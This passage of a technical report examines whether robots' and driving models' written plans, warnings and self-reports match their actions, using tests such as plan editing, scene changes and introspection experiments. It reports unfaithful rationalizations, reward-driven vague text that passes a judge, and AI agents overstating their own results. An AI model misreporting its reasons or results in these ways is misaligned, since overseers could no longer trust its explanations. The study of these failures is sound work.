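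If the cart can't complete the turn, it should brake and replace the arrow with "STOPPING" at the same moment. It should announce a new direction only after it has stopped, and then wait at least 1.3 seconds before moving.

Switching off the arrow would be too easy to miss, because the visitor may look at it once and then at her phone. Eisele and colleagues found that people noticed when a display stayed dark. In another video study, *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs*, 25 people did better with either of two displays that revealed a car wasn't yielding than with no display. But those participants were watching an approaching car for a cue.

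Under these rules, the cart will sometimes stop when it could have driven safely around something, and lunches will arrive later. It can avoid some of these stops by checking that the ward door is clear before it signals.

A vision-language-action model replaces its waypoints as new images come in, so it needs an extra component. This could be a separate program that stores the waypoints the signal was based on and compares each new set with them. If the cart has signaled a left turn and the new waypoints no longer lead left, the program would stop the cart. The signal would then depend on the waypoints rather than on the model's written plan, which may not match them.

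### Three ways to produce the words

The simplest way to produce a spoken message is from a template. If the committed path crosses the middle of the corridor to the left, the cart plays "turning left". There are only a few sentences, so testers can check every one. The message can still be wrong if an engineer has swapped left and right or the software reads an old path, but the fault will recur, so testers can find it.

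Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, review robots that build explanations from formal records of their tasks. They find that these explanations are mostly truthful but often long and hard for ordinary users to read. This is a minor problem for a two-word warning but a bigger one when a porter asks the cart why it took twice as long as usual.

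For questions like that, their own system uses the robot's records to calculate how long each completed job took, how many tasks it involved and how much human help it needed. It stores these facts, works out whether the job was typical, and retrieves a comparison with another job. It uses a language model only at the end, to reword the comparison as a short explanation. In a laboratory version of a factory inspection task, the explanations were shorter and clearer than the original text and kept its meaning, according to automatic measures.

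A language model given the right facts can still add others. A measure of similar meaning is also a weak safeguard, because "the cart is turning left" and "the cart is turning right" are similar in almost everything but direction, which is what people in a corridor need to know. If a hospital used a language model for live warnings, it would need a separate check that the direction in each sentence matched the committed path, so it might as well use the template.

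The third option is to train one network to produce both the words and the movement. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes blocks around a board. The network learned from expert movements, each with a caption describing the current step.

They tried both orders. A network that writes the sentence z before the action a follows the formula given earlier for models that plan in words. If the action comes first, the formula becomes

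π(a, z | o) = π(a | o) · π(z | a, o)

The sentence can then describe an action the network has already chosen, which seems more likely to make the announcement true. The action and the sentence can both be ready before the motors start, so the visitor still gets a warning.

Wulff and colleagues report more accurate actions with this order, but the evidence is weak. The average similarity in direction between the network's movements and the expert's rose from 0.01 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The size of the error didn't change. The sentences shared slightly more words with the captions by one measure and matched them slightly less well by another.

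Those scores compare the network's words with the expert's caption and its movement with the expert's movement, but they don't compare its words with its own movement. Suppose a network chooses between turning left and going straight on, and gets the sentence and the movement each right 80% of the time. The two can disagree in anywhere from 0% of cases, if the errors always coincide, to 40%, if they never do.

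The actions in this task are also tiny steps, whereas a caption describes a longer stretch of work. Choosing the next step commits the robot to very little, so even a sentence based on that step is partly a forecast. The template is the best of the three sources for a warning about movement. A language model is more useful for answering questions afterwards, when a wrong word is less likely to put someone in the cart's path.

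### When the cart drops its turn

Suppose the cart and the visitor are 6 metres apart when the cart lights its left arrow and says "turning left". She decides to step across to the cart's side of the corridor and pass behind it as it turns, rather than stop and wait. One second after the signal, someone starts pushing a bed out of Ward 4, and the planner changes the route so that the cart goes to the lifts first.

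The table compares a cart that switches off its arrow and drives on with one that follows the rules above. The assumptions are that the visitor keeps walking at 1.3 metres per second and takes 1.3 seconds to respond to any change, and that the second cart needs one second to stop.

| Time after the signal | Cart that drives on | Cart that stops first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | The arrow goes out. The gap is 4.0 m. | "STOPPING" replaces the arrow and the cart brakes. The gap is 4.0 m. |
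| 1.3 s | She responds to the original signal and steps into the cart's path. The gap is 3.4 m. | She steps to the same side. The gap is 3.4 m. |
| 2.3 s | She responds to the missing arrow. The gap is 1.4 m and they will meet in 0.7 s. | She responds to the new message. The cart is standing still, 2.0 m away. |

The first cart could have gone straight on harmlessly if it had never signalled, but its signal has led her to move into its path. A false turn signal can therefore endanger someone, not just delay them. Emergency braking might still prevent a collision, but it would have to act in the last metre or so.

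The second cart waits for her to go round it. It then shows an arrow pointing straight ahead, waits another 1.3 seconds and sets off for the lifts. If she is also waiting for it to move, the cart can show the arrow and set off in the same way after a few seconds, as long as it stops again if she steps forward.

If the bed appears when the cart is halfway through its turn, the cart will stop across the corridor. It shouldn't swing back to its old lane, because she may now be walking there. It has to wait until she has passed or the doorway is clear.

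Most changes of plan are less urgent than a bed in the doorway. If the hospital's dispatch software sends the cart a new destination during the turn, the cart can finish the turn before acting on it. The cart should also record every signal it withdraws, with the time, place and reason. If it withdraws one turn signal in ten at Ward 4 but hardly any elsewhere, it is probably committing to the turn there before its sensors can detect whether the doorway is clear.

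## Testing whether a robot's written plan matches its actions

If the hospital's cart runs on a vision-language-action model, it may write a plan before each movement. The hospital could show this text on the cart's screen as a warning, or keep it to explain the cart's actions later. A warning only has to match what the cart does next. Testers can measure this with the mismatch rate, the share of cases in which a robot's signal or statement disagrees with what it then does. An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that the text helped produce the movement. Researchers have tested both properties, mostly with driving models and simulated robot arms.

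### How a model learns to write and act

Papers on VLAs call the written plan an "embodied chain-of-thought". Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, turned π0, an existing VLA that doesn't write plans, into one that does. They started with recorded demonstrations of a simulated arm doing jobs such as putting soup and butter in a basket. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, split each recording into steps and wrote a sentence for each step. The new model learned to write out the whole plan, along with what it has done so far and what it needs to do now. It then moves the arm until it produces a marker that switches it back to writing.

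Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

L = 0.5 · L_text + 0.5 · L_action

L_text measures how badly the model predicts Gemini's sentence, and L_action measures how badly it predicts the demonstrated movement. Neither term compares the model's own sentence with its own movement. The model also learns to predict movements with Gemini's sentence as input, so during training it never has to act on a plan it wrote itself.

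L_action doesn't force the model to use the written plan, either. If the camera image and the instruction are enough to predict the arm's next movement, the model can do so without using the plan.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, measured how well a driving model can score while ignoring its written plan. They trained several versions on about 50,000 samples from recorded real drives. Besides the camera images, the full model received the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal as text. They scored each version out of 100 on the driving it planned for the next three seconds.

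| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera, written plan and driving data | 92.56 |
| Driving data only, with no camera and no written plan | 92.92 |
| Camera and written plan, but no driving data | 54.56 |
| Full model, with a contradictory decision inserted into its plan | 92.39 |

A car's speed and recent path usually predict where it will go in the next three seconds, so the model learned to extend the path and relied little on other information. Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the recorded path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the model's written plan gave correct reasons for going one way, but the path it produced went the other. This version had already been through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward was for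 accurate driving and correct formatting, and the model could earn it without using its written plan.

The example texts also have a weakness, because a model that imitates them learns to justify a decision that someone has already made. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for these recordings after it was given the human driver's future path and told to explain it. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini write their examples in much the same way.

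### Four tests

Researchers use four kinds of test to find out how closely a plan and an action are connected. The table shows each test applied to the cart.

| Test | What the tester does | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the text against the action | Compares "turn left" with the waypoints | The text is a poor warning | Whether the text influenced the waypoints |
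| Simulate the action | Runs the waypoints in a simulated corridor and looks at where the cart ends up | The action won't achieve what the text describes | Whether the text influenced the action, and whether the real corridor behaves like the simulated one |
| Edit the plan | Replaces "turn left" with "go straight on" and keeps the image the same | The text doesn't control the action | Whether the original text described the scene correctly |
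| Change the scene | Removes the visitor from the image and lets the cart write a new plan | The visitor wasn't the reason for stopping, or the plan and the action respond differently | Whether the action changed because the text did |

### Checking the text against the action

The driving models that Foutter and colleagues tested write a scene description, a justification and a command, followed by 24 waypoints that cover six seconds. The researchers put five questions to each output:

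1. Does the scene description match the camera image?
2. Does the justification fit the scene?
3. Does the command follow from the justification?
4. Do the waypoints carry out the command?
5. Do the waypoints do what the justification says?

An output is fully consistent only if it passes all five checks. The last check catches a model that writes "slowing for the cyclist" but issues a vague command and keeps its speed.

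Gemini judged the tens of thousands of outputs because people would have taken far too long. To test its judgments, four people labelled 100 outputs. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.52 for the second check and between 0.68 and 0.83 for the others. The annotators often disagreed with one another too, with an average kappa between 0.48 and 0.69. Gemini was therefore about as reliable as one more annotator, except on the second check, where it agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another.

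The second check also differs from the paper's account, which says it compares the justification with the model's scene description. Gemini is instructed to compare the justification with the camera image instead, and not to use the description as evidence. A justification that matches the image but contradicts the description could therefore pass, although the first check should usually catch the faulty description.

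The table shows results for about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany. The models had trained on American roads. All four versions began with the same training on demonstrations, and three then had reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Fully consistent | Waypoints carry out the command | Waypoints match the justification | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
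| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Small path error only | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning that agrees with the expert examples | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Small path error and consistency | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Before reinforcement learning, almost three quarters of the outputs had at least one fault. Training with a reward based only on path accuracy raised full consistency by nearly 16 points. Most of that improvement was in the waypoints. The share of scene descriptions that matched the image rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%.

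However, better driving doesn't reliably bring better reasoning. In a separate comparison of 200 outputs from Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker Nvidia, reinforcement learning often improved the path when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

### Failures that come together

The model without reinforcement learning passed the five checks 48.0%, 68.5%, 95.1%, 60.1% and 43.2% of the time. If the failures were independent, it would pass all five in

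0.480 × 0.685 × 0.951 × 0.601 × 0.432 = 8.1%

of cases. The actual figure was 27.7%, so the failures cluster. An output that fails one check is more likely to fail others, which leaves more outputs with no fault at all.

Some of this follows from the design of the checks, since the first two depend on what is in the image and the last two depend on the waypoints. But suppose the overlap within each group were complete, so that every output with a correct scene description also had a fitting justification, and every output whose waypoints matched the justification also passed the third and fourth checks. If the two groups were still independent, only 0.480 × 0.432 = 20.7% of outputs would pass every check. There must therefore be some link between misdescribing a scene and driving a path that doesn't fit the text.

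Some scenes may be hard for the model on every check. Gemini also judged all the checks together, so one obvious fault may have made it more likely to fail the others. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could use a separate judge for each check, then look at where the remaining failures occur. A cart that is wrong in 5% of runs everywhere needs different treatment from one that is nearly always right in corridors but wrong half the time at ward doors.

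### Rewarding consistency

The consistency reward comes from a critic called Pinocchio, a small image-and-text model that estimates the probability c that an output passes a given check. Foutter and colleagues trained it on Gemini's labels for 40,000 outputs. Some outputs contained ordinary mistakes by the driving model, and others had a field replaced with one from another scene or contained an error that Gemini had inserted.

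Leaving out a small reward for the right layout, the driving model then tried to maximise

reward = −(path error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

The logarithm makes the penalty for clear contradictions large. A check with a 90% chance of passing lowers the reward by 0.11, while one with a 10% chance lowers it by 2.30.

Compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, this raised full consistency from 43.4% to 61.4%. The average path error grew by 15 centimetres, or 3.7%, although the paper gives the increase as about 5%. Full consistency was only about four points higher than in the version rewarded for imitating expert reasoning. That version described scenes better (76.9% against 69.2%), but its waypoints fit the text less closely, and that fit matters more for a warning on a screen.

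The 61.4% probably overstates how well the model does. Its critic learned from Gemini, and Gemini also graded the result, so the model may make errors that Gemini doesn't notice. Vague writing can also raise the score. Gemini's instructions count a justification as consistent with the waypoints if it makes no specific claim about movement, so "proceeding with care" is less likely to be marked wrong than "slowing to a stop", even though a visitor in the corridor needs the specific version. A fairer score would count a plan only if it makes a claim that the movement could contradict.

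### Simulating the action before running it

Checking a written plan such as "turn left" against a list of waypoints is fairly easy. Checking a robot arm's plan is harder, because a list of joint movements doesn't make it obvious whether the hand will pick up the soup or the cream cheese next to it. Wu and colleagues therefore simulate the movement and compare the outcome with the plan. They do this while the robot is working, so that the robot can reject an action that doesn't match the plan.

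After the model writes its next step, it generates ten possible action sequences. Each runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model would start writing again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, gets the written step, a picture from the start of the task and a picture of the predicted result, and answers yes or no to whether the result matches the step. The robot runs the first sequence that gets a yes.

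The method suits this model because its plans were usually better than its movements. On familiar tasks in one test, every plan was correct and most failures came from the arm's movements. With checking, the robot completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of steps it had already learned, choosing from ten candidates instead of taking the first raised success by 15%. When the researchers changed the camera position and background, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, still well above the other methods they tried.

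These figures come from tests in which the robot was itself in a simulator and the method used copies of that simulator, so the predictions could hardly go wrong. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica. The cart would also have to predict where the visitor will walk, which is what planners get wrong in the "reciprocal dance". The delay seems more manageable. The paper reports 347 milliseconds with ten candidates, during which the cart and the visitor would move about 70 centimetres closer together.

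The checker is also given only the predicted final picture. If the plan reads "wait for the visitor, then enter Ward 4", the cart ends up in the ward whether it waits for her or cuts in front of her. A checker for a corridor would need pictures from along the way.

If none of the ten candidates fits the plan, the robot has nothing good to choose from, though a cart could stop in that case. If the plan itself is wrong, the method helps the robot carry out the wrong plan.

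A failed attempt can also make a sound decision look bad. *Labference* (2026), a test of robots on laboratory tasks, separates the choice of an action from its execution. The VLAs it describes moved a weight that was wrong for the load. GPT models chose the right weight, but the robot sometimes dropped it. Both are task failures, but in the second case the robot was trying to carry out its stated plan. To someone nearby, a dropped weight is a mismatch whatever the cause, but an engineer needs to know whether to fix the robot's choice of action or its execution.

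### Why a consistent plan can still be a rationalization

Two robot carts could both write "turn left" whenever they are about to turn left. The first cart's network writes the plan from the camera image and then steers by the plan. In the second cart, one part of the network steers by the image while another part writes a sentence about it. The sentence and the turn agree because both parts respond to the same ward door in the image. The second cart's sentence is a rationalization, a plausible reason for an action that had a different cause.

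The two carts would score the same on all five consistency checks and in the simulator. They differ in π(a | z, o), the probability of an action a given the text z and the image o. In the first cart, this probability changes when the text changes, while in the second it equals π(a | o), the probability given the image alone. Ordinary driving can't reveal this difference because each image comes with the text that the network would normally write for it. To tell the carts apart, a tester has to supply a text that the network wouldn't have written for that image.

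Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that if every action comes about through the written steps, a perfect judge will find every output consistent. But even if the judge finds every output consistent, the actions may not have come about through those steps, as the second cart shows.

The second cart's text may still be an adequate warning in corridors like those the cart was trained in. In an unusual scene, however, the two parts of the network could respond differently, and the text would then not match the cart's movements. Staff would also be unable to correct the cart by rewriting its plan.

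### Editing the plan

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the written plans of four driving models just before the models produced their paths. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

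Δ = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

where each distance is the average gap between two paths produced by the same model. To compare models, they divided Δ by the change in the path when the model's cameras went blank.

They also ran a plain consistency check on the unedited outputs. Whenever a plan mentioned going left or right, they looked at whether the path ended up on that side. These are the results for three of the models on the same set of recorded drives:

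| Model | Effect of deleting the plan | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA looks like the second cart. Its path nearly always matched its text on one set of drives, and matched in 187 of 202 cases on another. But on that other set, inserting a decision from a different scene changed its path only 0.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA needs some text, but the content of that text has much less influence on its path.

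Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its plan, yet its stated direction matched its path no more often than chance. The second result is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and many of Alpamayo's plans describe a small nudge around an obstacle. If a car nudges left as planned, returns to its lane and then follows a bend to the right, it counts as a contradiction. Foutter and colleagues warned about this problem in their labelling instructions for Gemini, since a path on a curved road moves sideways even when the car keeps its lane. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would show how many of the 84 contradictions are real.

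The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but only version 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, and it responded more strongly to all three ways of changing the decision. Song and colleagues found no such improvement in their models, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

### A plan that does steer the robot

A robot's written plan can affect its actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new plan after every ten small movements of a simulated arm. They used ten tasks set in the same kitchen-like scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal which task the arm should do.

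Their edit replaced object names, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the plan or both, and ran 600 attempts in each condition.

| Instruction | Written plan | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
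| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot had the wrong instruction, supplying the correct plan raised success by 47.8 points. Neither the image nor the instruction helped identify the original task, so the improvement must have come from the plan. Supplying a wrong plan with a correct instruction lowered success by 20.8 points. The researchers looked at two of those failures, and in both the arm reached for the object that the altered plan named.

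The plan only partly controlled the arm. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct plan would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points short because the wrong instruction was still reaching the arm, bypassing the plan.

On three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, altering the plan lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. The same model can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the task. Testing the cart's plan in a corridor with one door would reveal little because the image already shows where to go, so the test needs two doors and an otherwise identical view.

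Editing a robot's plans can also improve its performance. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and others in which rewriting plans based on human feedback raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. A hospital that allows such edits has to control who can make them, because the robot will also act on bad edits.

### When the robot ignores its own waypoints

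A plan made of positions seems harder to ignore than one made of words. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-part model. A planner writes a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. A second network receives the waypoints, along with the images and the instruction, and produces continuous movement.

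They erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position, which tells the arm to stay where it is. The network controlling the arm starts from random noise, so its movements vary slightly from run to run. Erasing the target changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did, while swapping the main camera image changed it 2.81 times as much. In 500 simulated attempts at long tasks, the arm succeeded 91.0% of the time with or without its targets.

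The first repair fed the target into every layer of the second network. The arm then responded very strongly to the target, but succeeded in only 15% of attempts. In the training data, the distance from the current position to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements the network has to predict, so the network learned to cover that distance and largely stopped using the camera.

The version that worked limits the targets' influence to the early, rough stage of forming a movement. During training, it also blurs the targets and sometimes leaves them out, so that the network has to keep using its visual input. Success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets now lowered it by 7.4 points. Strong dependence on a plan is therefore a poor goal by itself, because the arm should also respond when someone moves the cup.

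This matters for the cart's turn arrow, which takes its direction from waypoints. In a model like the one Xie and colleagues started with, the arrow could match the planned waypoints exactly while the wheels responded to the camera images instead. The arrow has to use the last path the software computes before it commands the motors, and the program that watches for changes of plan has to check that same path.

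### Changing the scene

Editing a plan can't show whether the reason in the text was the real one. For that, the tester has to change the scene.

Manalu and colleagues tested three driving models by erasing an object that a model had named as a reason for its action. They removed the object from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the erased object as present or relevant, but the path didn't always change to match the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

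Foutter and colleagues instead used Gemini to paint hazards into 66 street scenes. The hazards included a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road and a falling cyclist. Each hazard required a new plan and a new path.

The model with the consistency reward did best. Its text responded properly in 18.2% of the 66 scenes and its waypoints in 31.8%, but both did, with the path changing for the stated reason, in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three for each of the other models. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

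The low joint figure is more informative. If the text and the waypoints had responded independently, both would have responded in 5.8% of scenes (0.182 × 0.318), or about four. The observed count was five, which is hardly more, even though the model had been trained for consistency. The joint score was stricter than the separate scores because it also required the right reason, and none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training. Still, these are the scenes where a passenger or pedestrian would most want the text to be right.

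The erased objects may have been an easier test because the model had already detected all of them, and detecting a new cyclist is harder than leaving out one that has been erased.

Changing the scene can also reveal that a robot passes an editing test for the wrong reason. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with a red and a blue object, one above the other. During training, the instruction "red" had gone with a downward movement. The researchers then moved the red object to the top. One model, GR00T-N1.6, picked the correct object in only 5% of attempts when the instruction named a colour, but in every attempt when it said "top" or "bottom". The model had apparently learned "red" as a word for moving down. Such a robot would still seem to follow the text in an editing test, because changing "red" to "blue"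 would change what it does.

Some tests give the robot a task that the scene makes pointless. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) runs a robot twice, once with a valid instruction and once with one that rests on a false premise, and compares the movements. It records whether the robot still approaches the same target, follows a similar path or moves less. For the cart, the equivalent would be an order to deliver lunch to a ward that has closed. This kind of test measures only what the robot does, not whether the model recognised the problem.

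### Tests on physical robots

Most of these results come from simulators or recorded drives, where mistakes couldn't hurt anyone and wheels couldn't slip. There is less evidence from physical robots, and it addresses different questions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* repeated some of its tests on real robots and found that the failures persisted, but those tests concerned instructions and scenes, not written plans.

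Xie and colleagues ran 180 trials in which a pair of real robot arms moved peppers and a banana between containers or placed objects on a shelf. The original model succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, a version with a faster planner in 46, and the version that also uses its targets properly in 51. With 60 trials each, these differences are too small to mean much. The faster planner did cut the time to write a plan from 1,094 milliseconds to 125. The researchers erased the targets only in simulation, so the physical trials don't show whether the real arms followed their plans.

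Some of the missing tests would be easier on a real cart than on recorded drives. The visitor can step out of the corridor, so the tester doesn't have to edit her out of the images and risk leaving traces. For the runs that need someone in the corridor, the tester could put a dummy in her place. Both runs in each pair could start from the same spot at the same speed. The tester would need to repeat each pair several times, because the cart may act differently from run to run.

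Editing the plan requires more cooperation from the manufacturer, since the tester has to change the plan after the robot writes it and before the robot moves. Trinh and colleagues note that some VLAs plan in predicted images or internal numbers, which people can't rewrite as they would a sentence. A hospital that bought a cart running on one of these models could still change the scene and watch how the cart moves, but it would have no written plan to compare with the movement.

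## Judging what a robot says about its own state

Suppose a porter finds the cart stopped outside Ward 4 with the lunches still on board and asks it what is wrong. It answers, "My battery is at 62%. I'm 80% sure the door is blocked. I stopped because of the bed, and I'm worried about being late." These are self-reports, meaning statements a robot makes about its own plans, reasons, confidence or internal state. The four claims don't deserve equal trust, and the porter has to decide whether to move the bed, call a technician or walk on.

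### How to check each claim

The cart's software logs the battery level, so a technician can check the cart's statement against the log. If the cart has a planner, its current goal is also logged. But if a vision-language-action model drives the cart, "I'm going to Ward 4" is only a forecast.

"80% sure" and progress reports such as "three quarters done" are computed estimates. The spoken figure may differ from the one the software computed, which testers can check in the log. The computed figure may also be inaccurate, and testers need many cases to find that out. If the cart reports on 50 occasions that it is 80% sure the door is blocked, the door should be blocked on about 40 of them. A single open door doesn't show that the estimate was inaccurate, because an 80% estimate should be wrong one time in five.

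"Because of the bed" gives a reason for braking. The log might show that the cart detected a bed just before it braked, but not that the bed caused it to brake. As with the reasons in a written plan, testing this requires removing the supposed cause, here the bed, and seeing whether the cart still brakes.

When the cart says "I'm worried", it claims to feel something, and no log or delivery record could confirm or refute that. A technician can trace the sentence to its source, perhaps a template for late deliveries or a language model that learned from human writing, but that doesn't settle whether the cart feels anything. The sentence also risks misleading people, and it is less useful to the porter than "the lunches are nine minutes late".

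As with spoken warnings, a template that copies values from the robot's log is safer than a language model, which may state a believable battery level without ever receiving the real one. Even a model that has the records may summarize them inaccurately. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that AI agents' write-ups of their own experiments overstated the results.

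A language model that generates only a robot's speech cannot observe the controller directly, so it can describe only what other software passes to it. Reports are harder to judge when one network produces both the words and the movement, or when a language model reports its own confidence. Such a model might have privileged access, meaning access to its own internal state that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Researchers have looked for privileged access mainly in language models without bodies.

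### A model against an outsider

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about itself that an outsider lacks by having both predict the model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

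The comparison with an outsider would be useful for robots too. Suppose a cart correctly predicts in 90% of cases whether it will stop for a bed, and a second model trained on the cart's logs does so in 88%. At most two points of the cart's accuracy could come from privileged access, since the logs are enough to achieve the rest.

Even the two points might come from differences in training data. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models that learned from different data may differ so much that each predicts itself better than the other can, without looking inward. They compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large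 Language Models* (2026) contrasts this result with that of Binder and colleagues and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

A stricter test is to ask the model about something it can't work out from common sense. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, and the models reported those weights accurately when asked. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions outside the original training.

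Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, which let them look at the machinery as well. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights for five attributes of some product. A character shopping for a washing machine might give noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50. With each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, a machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.5 scores

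−100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.5 = 5

and one with noise 0.6 and capacity 0.9 scores −15, so the character would pick the first. (Three of the five attributes are left out here.) The model saw only pairs of products and the right choice, never the weights. In a separate conversation, where it couldn't look back at its earlier choices, it had to state the weights as numbers.

Atkinson and colleagues inferred from the model's choices which weights it was actually using. They then calculated two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

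| Qwen3-32B | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind its choices, compared with the character's | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights it reported, compared with those behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Nobody trained the model to report anything, so the later figure is good evidence that accurate self-reports can emerge without training. The early figure, though, comes from a stage when the model already chose well but reported weights that had little to do with its choices. A hospital that judged its cart's explanations by how well the cart drove would be wrongly assuming that good performance implies accurate reports.

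The accuracy of the reports also depended on the model's size. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well as the largest, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to give accurate reports in this comparison. The versions with 4 and 8 billion ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the wrong way round, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why. Robots often run on small networks. For example, the language part of π0.5, a widely used VLA, has about 2 billion parameters.

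### Inserting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed. To make a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it. On some trials, but not others, Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity while it processed this prompt.

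When Lindsey injected a concept at the right layer of the network and at the right strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept to them. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Lindsey requires four things of a report before counting it as introspective. Applied to a cart that reports being unsure about a door, they would be:

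- Accuracy: the cart's internal estimate really is uncertain.
- Grounding: if the estimate were different, the report would be too.
- Internality: the cart doesn't work out that it is unsure by observing its own hesitant driving.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the fact that it is unsure, and doesn't merely turn the uncertainty straight into the word "unsure".

Injection tests grounding well because the researcher knows what changed inside the model. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last condition.

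In another experiment, Lindsey put the stray word "bread" into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intentional. This suggests that the report was based on internal activity as well as the visible text. Someone who can edit that activity can also get a model to claim a word that somebody else supplied.

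Lindsey stresses that failures are still the norm and that even a correct report may include invented details. When Opus 4.1 described the capital letters as an "overly intense" thought, researchers could verify only the detection and the concept. If a cart correctly reported a camera fault and added that the camera felt strained, only the report of the fault would deserve belief.

### What the input gives away

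Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that several of these results have simpler explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. The input alone must not be enough to produce the right report, and the report must come from a second-order process, one that represents something about the network's other representations. The second condition excludes systems like a thermostat, which responds reliably to a state without representing anything about that state.

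Singh and colleagues began with experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model is given sentences labelled according to its own internal activity and must predict the labels for new sentences. Models do this well above chance. But when they trained a simple classifier on the raw input, before the network had processed it, the classifier did at least as well. In a related test, they defined the labels using an arbitrary direction in the network's activity that had no connection with meaning, and the models' accuracy dropped to about what they would get by always giving the most common answer.

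Another experiment they re-examined, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models a prompt that contradicted something they had learned, such as the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The models then had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their own activity favoured the learned answer and the contradicting one. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time about the learned answer and 54% about the contradicting one. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no indication of a false claim, scored 50% and 55%. The classifier beat Gemma 3-27B by a wider margin.

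The same thing could easily happen with the cart. If it reports low confidence whenever the corridor is dark, a nurse could make the same report by looking at the corridor. The report may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the cart checked its own state.

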